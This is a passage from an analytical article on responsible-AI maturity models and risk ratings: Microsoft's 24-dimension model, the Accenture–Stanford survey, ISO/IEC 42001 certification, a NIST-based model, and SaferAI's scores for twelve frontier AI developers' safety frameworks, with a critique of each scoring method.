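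The result has 24 dimensions in three groups, which Microsoft draws as a pyramid with the organizational foundations at the bottom.

| Group | Dimensions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational foundations | 5 | Leadership and culture, policy, compliance processes, knowledge resources, tools |
| Team approach | 10 | Whether teams value RAI, when they start on it, why they build a product, how disciplines work together |
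| RAI practice | 9 | Accountability, transparency, privacy, security, and identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring risks |

Each dimension has five levels, called latent, emerging, developing, realizing and leading. Vorvoreanu and colleagues describe Level 5 as highly aspirational and expect most organizations to be near the bottom. They also say that moving between the lower levels usually takes more work, because a company has to create practices that it later only needs to formalize.

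The interviews carefully recorded what experienced people consider mature. They could not show which practices had prevented harm, because nobody compared products that had caused harm with products that had not. The choice of participants also influenced the content. The team specialized in user experience (UX), the study of how people use and understand a product, and many of the people it consulted were UX researchers and designers. Two of the 24 dimensions are explicitly about UX staff. On a third, which covers timing, a team that considers RAI early but brings in UX staff late can reach only Level 3. A panel of security engineers would probably have set a different condition.

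### Reporting harms at five levels

One of the foundations is "RAI compliance processes and infrastructure". Each of its levels includes an example about reporting the harms that a company's AI systems cause:

| Level | Reporting of harms |
|---|---|
| 1. Latent | "no structured process in place for employees to report RAI harms" |
| 2. Emerging | "an informal process for reporting RAI harms" |
| 3. Developing | "a structured process for reporting RAI harms", such as a company-wide one for high-risk uses |
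| 4. Realizing | The company also passes the information to the relevant staff and addresses harms "on a case-by-case basis" |
| 5. Leading | Reporting is part of how teams develop and deploy AI, with "a fully functioning RAI response process" for different types of harm |

The order of the levels is sensible, and a manager could use it to see what to build next. But no level depends on how many harms staff report, how quickly the company fixes them or whether they happen again. A fifteen-person firm that fixes every reported harm within a day could stay at Level 2 because its process is informal, while a company of 50,000 could reach Level 4 with a reporting system that its staff are afraid to use.

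Other dimensions have similar gaps at the top. To reach Level 5 in policy, a company needs a policy "so forward-thinking that it informs external policies", such as laws and standards. This measures influence as much as safety, and Microsoft can achieve it far more easily than the hospital billing team could. The leadership dimension has a more useful test, because a Level 5 company does not release an AI product until it has addressed at least the major known risks. An outsider with access to records of past releases could check this, but a company that looks less hard for risks will know of fewer and so could pass more easily.

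### One rule for levels and another for averages

A team has to satisfy all the criteria of one level in a dimension before it moves to the next, so the minimum rule applies within each dimension. Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise against adding up or averaging scores across dimensions. They argue that Level 5 in tools is worth less than Level 5 in leadership, and that progress in one dimension often depends on another. For example, good tools achieve little if nobody has a reason to use them.

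They allow a company to average several teams' levels within one dimension, although this conflicts with their own point that the steps between levels are unequal. They also warn that teams can differ greatly and advise companies to direct their efforts accordingly.

Microsoft intends the model for planning workshops, where people from different parts of the business choose a few dimensions to work on, for example over the next six months. They decide which level to aim for in each and list the actions needed to get there. Vorvoreanu and colleagues recommend that leaders and teams both rate the company, and they treat any disagreement as a sign that there is room to improve. This may be the best idea in the model, because if executives rate the company's leadership at Level 4 and engineers rate it at Level 2, the difference is informative even if neither rating is accurate.

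In 2023 the next step was to try the model out with teams inside Microsoft. *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), the peer-reviewed version, has a more cautious title and presents the 24 dimensions as "an initial step towards a RAI maturity model". According to the abstract, the dimensions show which factors influence an organization's maturity, and the interviews are further evidence that these factors depend on each other, that collaboration matters and that teams should start early. The abstract includes no claim that organizations at higher levels cause less harm.

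### A survey of 1,000 organizations

In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) tried to measure companies' responsible AI maturity, which Microsoft's team had sought to describe. Three of the seven researchers were at Stanford University and four at Accenture, a consultancy that also paid for the work. The abstract lists 1,000 organizations in 20 industries and 19 regions, but the methods section gives 19 industries and 20 countries. The charts also list 19 industries, so the two numbers are probably swapped in the abstract.

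They score each company from 0 to 100 on two scales. *Organizational maturity* covers eight subjects: governance structure, risk management, risk identification, risk mitigation, monitoring, cybersecurity, support from leadership, and training. For each subject, an executive picks which of five descriptions, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, best fits the company. In risk identification, for example, a company that knows its risks but has no structured way to find them gets 25 points. The organizational score is the average of the eight.

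*Operational maturity* covers what the company does to its AI systems. The executive first picks the risks relevant to the company, such as privacy breaches or unreliable output, and then reports how far the company has introduced each listed safeguard against them. A safeguard scores 100 points if it is "fully operationalized" and 0 otherwise, and the operational score is again the average.

Both scores convert to levels the same way. Up to 12.5 points is Level 1, up to 37.5 is Level 2, up to 62.5 is Level 3, up to 87.5 is Level 4, and anything higher is Level 5.

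| Level | Organizational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| 2. Assessing | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| 3. Determined | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| 4. Managed | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| 5. Optimized | 8.9% | 0.8% |

No company reached Level 5 on both scales. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies have written policies and set up committees but have not put the safeguards into practice, and they warn that this could give outsiders a false sense of security.

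### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

That conclusion may well be true, but the two scales score unfinished work differently. On the organizational scale, a company that is still rolling out a structured approach to identifying risks gets 50 points, and one that is still rolling out its risk management framework gets 75. On the operational scale, a safeguard that a company is still rolling out gets no points.

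For six safeguards against misuse and overreliance, such as filters and user training, between 43 and 48 per cent of respondents reported full operation, and another 31 to 33 per cent were rolling the safeguard out. The scoring gives these six an average of about 45 points. If a safeguard in progress earned 50 points, the average would be about 62, much closer to the average organizational score of about 70. This suggests that a good part of the gap between the operational and organizational scores comes from the scoring, although the six safeguards are only part of the operational scale and the overall gap might not close.

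The averaging rule raises the organizational scores. A company with 100 points in seven of the eight subjects and 0 in monitoring still averages 87.5, on the border between Levels 4 and 5. Reuel and colleagues defend a simple average for the safeguards, saying that each safeguard's importance depends on context and that they could not justify any particular weights. That is a fair reason not to invent weights, though weighting the safeguards equally is also a choice.

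A company can also score higher on the operational scale by selecting fewer risks, since it has to report safeguards only for the risks it selects. Suppose company A selects only privacy and has all six privacy safeguards, so it scores 100. Company B has the same six, but it also selects reliability and accountability and has 5 of the 13 safeguards for those. With 11 of 19 safeguards, B scores 58, two levels below A, although it has every safeguard that A has and five more. In the survey, each additional risk was associated with an operational score about 0.65 points lower. Reuel and colleagues suggest that a larger number of risks is harder to manage, which may be true, but the scoring method would tend to produce the same pattern.

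Tracking and reporting incidents is one of the accountability safeguards. Only 26 per cent of respondents selected accountability as a relevant risk, so most companies could ignore incident tracking without lowering their scores.

### Who answered

An outside firm recruited the respondents in February and March 2024. All were senior executives at companies with at least about $500 million in annual revenue. The survey excluded companies that did not use AI and executives who had no view of decisions about RAI. It also ended early for anyone who named no AI risk and expected no regulation. Given how respondents were selected, it is unsurprising that no company was at Level 1 for organizational maturity.

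The executives were also assessing their own work. Chief executives and board members were among the people invited to answer, and one of the eight subjects is how far the chief executive or the board supports RAI. On that subject, 79 per cent said that these leaders take full responsibility and lead the effort. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have given flattering answers and that the sample may not represent large companies in general. They used anonymity and questions worded in opposite directions to reduce bias.

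A single executive may also not know what the rest of the company does. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) reports that an assessment of several business units in one organization found that regions and departments practiced RAI differently and that accountability for risk oversight was inconsistent. A single answer from headquarters would not have shown this, much as Motorola's Level 4 rating did not show that it had projects at Levels 1 and 2.

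The analysis also shows signs of haste. The paper gives two figures, 25 and 42 per cent, for the share of companies with a dedicated RAI role among their top executives. Reuel and colleagues also report that companies more exposed to regulation were less mature on both scales, but they probably read this result backwards. Their question about regulation has answers numbered from 1 (already regulated) through 2 and 3 (expecting it within three or five years) to 4 (not expecting it) and 5 (unsure). Organizational maturity falls by 2.1 points for each step up that list. If the analysis used those numbers as they stand, the companies furthest from regulation scored lowest. The equation supports this reading, because it gives the correct average score of about 70 with the answers in this order and a score almost three points too low with the order reversed. Regulated companies may therefore do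 more, or they may just have had more practice in describing what they do.

Reuel and colleagues' work is more accountable to readers than most in the field. They found that many earlier questionnaires, including some from large companies, had unclear scoring or undefined terms. They published their own questions, level descriptions and scoring rules, so anyone can check the problems described above. Accenture still had an interest in the result, because companies that learn they are behind on safeguards may hire a consultancy.

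### Different ladders and the same kind of evidence

| Model | Levels | Evidence | Publisher's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Five for each of 24 dimensions, with no total | Leaders' and teams' own ratings | AI products |
| Accenture and Stanford, 2024 | Five on each of two scales | An executive's answers to a questionnaire of about half an hour | Accenture sells consulting |
| BCG, 2021 | Four stages | Senior executives' answers to a survey | Consulting |

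The same company could be "leading" on BCG's scale and "managed" on Accenture's. BCG put 21 per cent of organizations in its top stage. Three years later, Accenture and Stanford put 9 per cent in their top stage for organizational maturity and under 1 per cent for operational maturity. The two surveys used different stages, questions and samples, so the lower figures do not show that companies got worse.

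Unlike a full CMMI appraisal, none of the three requires an outsider to look at documents. They rely on statements alone, which keeps them cheap. Models that follow public standards at least give outsiders a common list to check against.

Flevy, a website that sells business documents, offers a 26-slide presentation called *Responsible AI (RAI) Maturity Model* for $29. It covers "organizational foundations", the name of the first group in Microsoft's model. On the same website, *Responsible AI (RAI) Maturity Model* (Bridges, 2025) discusses the "team approach", the name of Microsoft's second group, and calls responsible AI "the corporate buzzword of the decade". The Responsible AI Institute's *Our Responsible AI Maturity Model* describes maturity in organizations, teams and individuals, and the institute published a certification scheme for RAI in 2021. Publishers have a reason to make levels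 attainable if they sell certificates and hard to reach if they sell advice.

### Do higher scores mean fewer incidents?

Nobody seems to have shown that companies with higher RAI maturity scores have fewer AI incidents or cause less harm. Microsoft published its levels before trying them out. Reuel and colleagues compared maturity with the risks that executives named and the regulation they expected, but not with actual incidents or harm. *Piloting a Maturity Model for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Ferreira, Grilo and Maia, 2025) describes a Portuguese case study, which tests whether people can apply a model but cannot show whether high scorers do better than low scorers.

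The wider research has the same gap. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of RAI in industry, published up to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them and surveys appeared in 28, but only two included controlled experiments. The studies suggest that staff have become more aware of RAI, that the work has become more routine and that companies use more tools and guidelines. They also report too little training, uneven support from management and tools that do not suit people's daily work. Deng and colleagues want researchers to follow companies over time and to evaluate safeguards in real workplaces. They included only research with human participants, so their review would have missed a study that relied on incident records alone. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, although the problems they describe reflect poorly on industry.

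Testing whether more mature companies cause less harm would be hard, partly because maturity affects how many incidents a company notices. Suppose company A's AI systems cause 100 incidents a year and its staff notice 10 per cent of them, while company B's systems cause 40 and its staff notice 60 per cent. A records 10 incidents and B records 24, so B looks more than twice as bad although its systems cause fewer than half as many. Press reports are also unreliable for this comparison, because journalists pay more attention to famous companies. Researchers could instead have the same outside testers look for faults in both companies' products, then compare the results with maturity scores collected beforehand. They would also have to allow for how many people use each product and how dangerous a fault could be.

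The software studies were easier to do, because customers reported defects whether or not the contractor was mature, but their estimates were still modest and somewhat uncertain.

### Tools for discussion

Defenders of these models usually say they exist to start a useful conversation. Vorvoreanu and colleagues say that a company is using their model correctly if it leads to learning and to discussions about organizational change. They call it a map and warn against using it "as a measurement tool for punitive purposes". They also think that looking ahead to the higher levels matters more than identifying the current one. On this view, it is unfair to expect the models to have predictive validity.

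This is a reasonable defence of Microsoft's workshops. A team can use the table of levels to discover that its staff have nowhere to report harms, which is useful whatever its score. The defence is much weaker for a survey that ranks regions and industries by average score, or for a maturity stage that a company can quote to its customers.

Microsoft can advise against a total score, but customers can still ask for one. Software buyers similarly made Humphrey's motivational framework a condition of contracts.

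The claim that the models start useful conversations can also be tested, and it is easier to test than a claim about incidents. A company with 40 product teams could hold the workshop with 20 chosen at random and discuss the same risks with the other 20 without using the maturity levels. Six months later, someone who does not know which teams attended the workshop could count the safeguards each team had added.

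## 2023–2026: Public standards and process assessment for AI

Microsoft's levels and Accenture's scores measure companies against each publisher's own list of good practices. Since 2023, public and international bodies have offered lists that no single company controls. Two of these, neither of them a maturity model, came out in 2023. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, in December.

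Suppose the hospital billing team adds an AI feature that suggests a billing code for each treatment. It could use any of these instruments:

| Instrument | Example | What the team gets | What a hospital can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A list of recommended activities | Whatever the team chooses to report |
| Certifiable management standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate or nothing | An outside auditor found that the team's management of AI met the requirements, within a stated scope |
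| Graded model | A maturity model based on the NIST framework | Scores, often from 1 to 5 | How far the team has got, if the hospital trusts whoever scored it |

The NIST framework has four parts. *Map* covers identifying how an AI system could affect people, *measure* covers testing for those effects, *manage* covers acting on the results, and *govern* covers the policies and roles behind the other three. Each part is divided into short recommendations, one of which is to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST has published graded tiers for cybersecurity and privacy, but its AI framework has no levels and no official certificate.

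### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organization runs some part of its work. Snowflake's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023の解説*, a Japanese-language guide from a data company that holds the certificate, describes how to set up and run one for AI. An organization decides which AI systems to include, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex to the standard lists controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and the effects of AI systems on people. The organization records the controls it has adopted, and its reasons, in a *statement of applicability*.

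The billing team could include the code suggester and leave out a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The team might require a person to check any suggestion worth more than $1,000. An auditor would look for evidence that someone is responsible for the rule and that staff follow it. But Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls, so another company could set the limit at $50,000 and also pass.

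Private certification firms, not ISO, do the audits, and a companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those firms. Governments or industry usually have a separate body that accredits the firms. In January 2026 the UK's accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution.

Passing an audit does not show how far a company exceeded the requirements. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* (2026), auditors recertified Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and found no failures to meet the standard and no points to improve. Since the first certificate, Microsoft had made GPT-5 the default model, added Anthropic's models as an option, and reorganized its reviews so that senior staff concentrate on higher-impact features. A Microsoft manager called recertification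 "the annual proof point of continuous improvement", but it is better evidence that the process still met the standard after these changes, because a company could pass twice without improving.

### Which frontier developers hold a certificate

Anda Bologa of CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certificates differ considerably in scope. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Copilot and its chat feature, and the 2026 audit added Copilot Studio. Microsoft also announced certification for a security product and for its Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI's models. Amazon's certificate of November 2024 covers four services, according to Bright Defense's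 *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*. Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* reports that IBM's certification covers the management system for a family of language models.

Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, an accredited certification firm, had issued its certificate. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as the API, through which developers use its models.

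It is less clear whether OpenAI is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. An OpenAI page on security describes its information security and privacy credentials as "certifications", but says only that the company "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its products and models. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a July table of audited products, has no column for the standard, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* leaves it out of a list of four ISO certifications. OpenAI may hold a certificate that these pages omit. But any company can maintain a management system without an outside audit, so a customer who cares about the difference should ask for the certificate and its scope.

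The scopes that Google and Microsoft publish cover products and services for customers. They omit the internal use of new models before release, when a developer's staff may already be giving a very capable model access to code and computers. Anyone judging catastrophic risk needs to know about this internal use, though a customer buying office software may not.

### A maturity model built on the NIST framework

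*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turned NIST's recommendations into a graded model. It cites earlier research by Dotan and others on large companies in 2022, which found that 76 per cent made commitments on AI ethics, employed AI ethics staff or promoted their ideas on the subject, but only 9 per cent documented their data and models and 2 per cent kept a log of incidents.

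They had two main objections to the company models. The first was to the order of the levels. Salesforce's model, for instance, puts written policies before practice. That may suit a large corporation, but a startup they consulted feared a low rating because it had no company-wide policies, although it was already doing the work. The second was that technology companies were each defining good governance in their own terms while lobbying regulators on the subject.

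Their questionnaire has 60 statements by their count, though the appendix lists 59. Each describes a checkable action, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to this AI system". The statements fall into nine topics and three stages of a system's life: planning, building and deployment. A team that has not released its system skips the deployment statements, and an evaluator short of time can score the nine topics instead of every statement.

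The evaluator judges each answer as low, medium or high on three metrics:

- *Coverage* is how many of NIST's recommended activities the company carries out.
- *Robustness* is how well it carries them out. The work should be regular, systematic and adaptable, with trained staff, enough resources, and the involvement of senior managers and the main departments.
- *Input diversity* is how widely the company consults people inside and outside it, such as customers and civil society groups.

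A low counts as one point, a medium as two and a high as three. The total determines the score, and the last column shows how many of the 27 possible combinations produce each score.

| Points | Score | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 | 9 |
| 6–7 | 3 | 13 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |

Nearly half the combinations give a 3, and they describe very different companies. A company that tests for every risk and consults everybody, but tests haphazardly, gets 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 points. A company that tests thoroughly for every risk but consults nobody also gets 7, because the rule effectively averages the scores.

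Evaluators can then average the scores by the four parts of the NIST framework or by subject, such as privacy or fairness. Suppose a company scores 4.6 for *govern* and 1.8 for each of the other parts. Its overall average would be 2.5, which would hide the fact that it writes policies but seldom carries them out. Dotan and colleagues consider this pattern a possible sign of "ethics washing", or using ethics to look good. Averages by subject can also show that a company talks about privacy but ignores fairness.

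### OpenAI and Duolingo on measuring risk

As an example, Dotan and colleagues scored two companies on the topic "We measure our potential negative impacts", using one public document for each. They scored OpenAI on a statement of about 1,200 words from April 2023 on its approach to safety, and Duolingo on an 18-page set of standards for its English test, which uses AI to write and mark questions.

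| Metric | OpenAI | Duolingo |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low: performance and privacy, but not fairness or copyright | High: most of NIST's subjects, but not the environment or copyright |
| Robustness | Low: almost no detail about how the work is done | Medium: detailed goals, but little evidence that staff follow them |
| Input diversity | Low: one sentence on learning from use | Low: no direct consultation of test takers or universities |
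| Score | 1 | 3 |

Duolingo's six points give it a 3. The scores reflect what companies publish at least as much as what they do, since a company that tests carefully but publishes little would look like one that does not test. Dotan and colleagues ask evaluators to record whether they found evidence that a company does not follow a practice or simply found no evidence that it does, but both can lead to the same low score.

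They also mention OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, a 27-page plan for catastrophic risk, and say it suggests a high degree of robustness in that one area, but it did not count towards the score. If it had raised OpenAI's robustness to high, the company would have had five points and a score of 2. No statement under this topic is specifically about catastrophic risk, so a developer with excellent tests for biological weapons and nothing else would get little credit for them. That is reasonable in a general model of responsible AI, but it makes the score a poor guide to how a frontier developer handles its worst risks.

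The worked example also refers to a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", although the rest of the paper uses a five-point scale. A score of 3 is the midpoint of the five-point scale but the second-highest score on the four-point scale.

Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations" between evaluators and call the subjectivity "a feature, not a bug", because the reasons for a score matter more than the score itself. That is a fair position for a company improving itself, but they also chose the NIST framework partly to make organizations comparable, which requires evaluators to agree. They had tried the model with startup leaders, investors and ethics experts, including NIST staff, and planned to record how groups of evaluators score the same evidence. They concede that a company could score well and still cause harm, since the model doesn't assess whether the company's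 efforts succeed.

### Models from MITRE, OWASP and ISACA

MITRE, which helped the SEI write the 1987 questionnaire, published an AI maturity model in 2023. Its five levels grade an organization's readiness to adopt AI, with responsible use as one of six areas, which is why Dotan and colleagues group it with IBM's and PwC's models. In August 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of software security flaws, released an AI Maturity Assessment with three levels, adapted from its older model for secure software development. It is closer than MITRE's model to the work of building a system because it includes design, testing and operation.

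Version 3.0 of ISACA's CMMI had no separate domain for AI at its release, so an appraisal of an AI company would use existing domains such as development and data management.

The car industry has gone further with process ratings. Version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, which the German carmakers' association published in late 2023, added machine learning processes, including model training and testing. Assessors rate each process separately, using the method in the ISO/IEC 33000 family, the successor to ISO/IEC 15504. ISO/IEC 5338, also published in 2023, describes AI life-cycle processes that assessors can examine, but it contains no ratings.

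### Safety frameworks and risk management standards

None of these graded models centres on catastrophic risk, which frontier developers address in their own safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including the general standard ISO 31000, its application to AI, and a standard for medical devices. The paper mostly leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard covers how an organization runs its processes overall, and risk management is only one part of that.

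| Step | Risk management standards | Developers' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A broad search, with attention to what nobody knows yet | Mostly a list fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Setting limits | Likelihood and severity, with reasons | Levels of model capability, usually described in words |
| Analysing risks | Several techniques that check one another | Mainly tests of the model, sometimes with early signs that trigger deeper tests |
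| Deciding | A wide range of possible actions | Often specific consequences, such as withholding release |
| Learning from incidents | No explicit reporting procedure in the general standards | Reporting procedures in some frameworks |

The most serious gap in the frameworks is that developers' thresholds tend to describe what a model could help someone do, without stating how likely the harm is or how much would be acceptable. Aviation rules, by contrast, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take about 67 years to reach a billion hours, so an airline can work out what the limit means for its fleet.

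Without such figures, nobody can tell whether a company treats its risks consistently. Suppose a model at the biological threshold creates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, while one at the cyber threshold creates a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000. The expected deaths are 100 and 10 a year, respectively, but the company may call both thresholds "high". Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the tiers in the frameworks correspond to equal risk. Writing down even a rough estimate would at least give others something to dispute, although any figure for a biological attack would be largely guesswork, without the long record of flights that aviation can draw on.

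The medical device standard also lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically examining how the differences between the devices could create hazards. Some AI developers use results from comparable models to decide which tests to run or how thoroughly to test. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether these developers examine the differences between models as carefully.

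The standards offer little guidance on several things a frontier developer needs. Some frameworks provide for outside experts to test a model or try to break its safeguards. They also provide for testers to give the model extra tools, so that they do not underestimate what customers could make it do. Standards bodies usually review their documents only every few years, which is too slow for such details. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, two areas where the companies' practices differ.

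Ziosi and colleagues compared documents, so some of the missing reasoning may exist inside the companies. They used the versions available in 2025, and developers revise these documents often. A clear framework or detailed standard is not evidence that staff follow it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether they do, but only for the systems and rules the company has put in scope.

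## 2024–2026: Scoring frontier developers' risk management

SaferAI rates and ranks AI companies on how they manage risk. It published its first ratings in October 2024, and press coverage in 2025 described them as measuring risk management maturity. As with a capability maturity model, assessors compare a company with a list of good practices. They give a higher score for a closer match but do not assign levels.

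For the 2024 edition, SaferAI's researchers read everything a company had published, including research papers and the documents that accompany new models. For the later edition, described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), they read only each company's safety framework. They reasoned that a research paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework is a commitment to keep doing it. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Its 2025 framework did not commit to this, so SaferAI gave the company no credit for it. The narrower scope also stops companies from gaining points just by publishing a lot. But a difference in a company's scores between the two editions may reflect the new method rather than a change at the company.

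### From 65 criteria to one percentage

The later edition has 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. The last two columns show the median score of the 12 companies and the score a company would get if it matched the best of them on each criterion.

| Dimension | What a framework should contain | Median | Best of all peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and models of how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
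| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, and thresholds that trigger safeguards | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and checks that they still work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |

The criteria come from a 2025 paper that adapted practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Three of the six people who wrote the ratings also worked on that paper, so SaferAI is partly measuring companies against its own proposal. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and did not expect high scores.

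Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A company gets 0 if its framework does not mention the subject, 50 if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 if the treatment is exemplary. A statement that the company "may" do something should score lower than a promise that it will. The grades are ordinal, like maturity levels, so the averages depend partly on the numbers SaferAI chose.

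For some criteria, a company can earn its score in either of two ways. Amazon got 90 for describing its security measures (weighted 60 per cent) and 50 for evidence that they are sufficient (40 per cent), which gives it a security score of 74. If it had promised outside verification good enough to score 90, its security score would have been 90.

One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores. This is a sensible way to make the scores consistent, but it does not measure reliability as the SPICE trials did, because the reviewers were checking existing scores. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50.

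They also published their reasons and supporting quotations, more than 100,000 words in all, so that readers can check the scores. Some of the arithmetic is wrong. Naver, a South Korean internet company, has a subtotal of 15 per cent for its risk thresholds, although none of the three scores it is based on is above 10. Several other companies have similar errors in the same subtotal, but correcting them would change any company's overall score by at most about half a point.

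### A pause policy that scored 50

One criterion is whether a company will put development on hold if it cannot introduce the safeguards that a model requires. SaferAI scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's name for its safety framework, from May 2025. The policy had three relevant commitments:

- If a model needed stricter security, Anthropic would pause training of equally or more capable models until that security was in place.
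- If it could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".
- If interim measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

Stelling and colleagues gave this 50 per cent. They credited the explicit commitments but objected that Anthropic had not defined the interim measures in advance, which left its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer a lot of discretion. They also wanted Anthropic to state at what point risk becomes unacceptable and under what conditions it would withdraw a model.

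OpenAI, Meta and xAI also scored 50. xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". This seems to deserve a lower score than Anthropic's promise to pause, given SaferAI's own rule about the word "may". Amazon got 25 because it promised not to deploy an unsafe model but did not promise to stop developing it. Google DeepMind got 10 and Cohere got 0.

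The criterion makes up 20 per cent of a group of criteria. That group is 65 per cent of the risk analysis dimension, which is a quarter of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25 per cent

This is about twice the average weight of a criterion. Anthropic's 50 per cent on it adds about 1.6 points to its overall score.

### Results for twelve companies

The companies are the 12 that had published a framework after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The last column shows the lowest of the four dimension scores and is not a SaferAI score.

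| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 7% |
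| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median overall score is 18 per cent. SaferAI left out six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that made the same promise in Seoul but had published no framework, so a company can avoid a bad score by not publishing one. If SaferAI had given each of the six a zero, the median would have been 13.5 per cent.

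A company that copied the strongest commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could do much better without inventing anything. They are probably right about governance, where the best commitments add up to 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI company could appoint them too. In risk analysis, the best commitments add up to only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well.

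The figure of 54 is probably somewhat too high, though. It combines the highest of 12 judgments on each criterion, and the highest is the most likely to have been generous. Also, 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five that SaferAI considers the frontier. A company with less capable models can more easily promise strict safeguards because it may never have to use them. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

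Some of the lowest scores are on subjects that matter most for catastrophic risk. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10. The median for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent. No company stated an acceptable probability of severe harm, a gap that Ziosi and colleagues had also noticed. A few did describe the harm. OpenAI, for instance, defined it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

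### First place depends on the scoring rule

Anthropic's four scores total 137 and OpenAI's 133, an average lead of one point for Anthropic. If each company were rated by its weakest dimension, as under the CMM's minimum rule, OpenAI would lead by 28 to 21. Microsoft would fall from joint sixth to joint ninth, and xAI from joint eighth to joint last.

Anthropic's lead also depends on the weights. SaferAI gave each of the four dimensions 25 per cent, and Anthropic leads mainly because of governance, where it is 14 points ahead. If governance counted for less than about 19 per cent, with the rest divided equally among the other three dimensions, OpenAI would come first. It is hard to say whether that weighting would be less reasonable.

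The minimum rule has some appeal here because the dimensions depend on one another. A company that never identifies a risk cannot set a threshold for it, however good its board is. But applying the rule to all 65 criteria would give every company an overall score of zero, because all 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The CMM could use the minimum rule because it required only some of its practices at each level. SaferAI has not said which of its criteria a company must meet before the others count.

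### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

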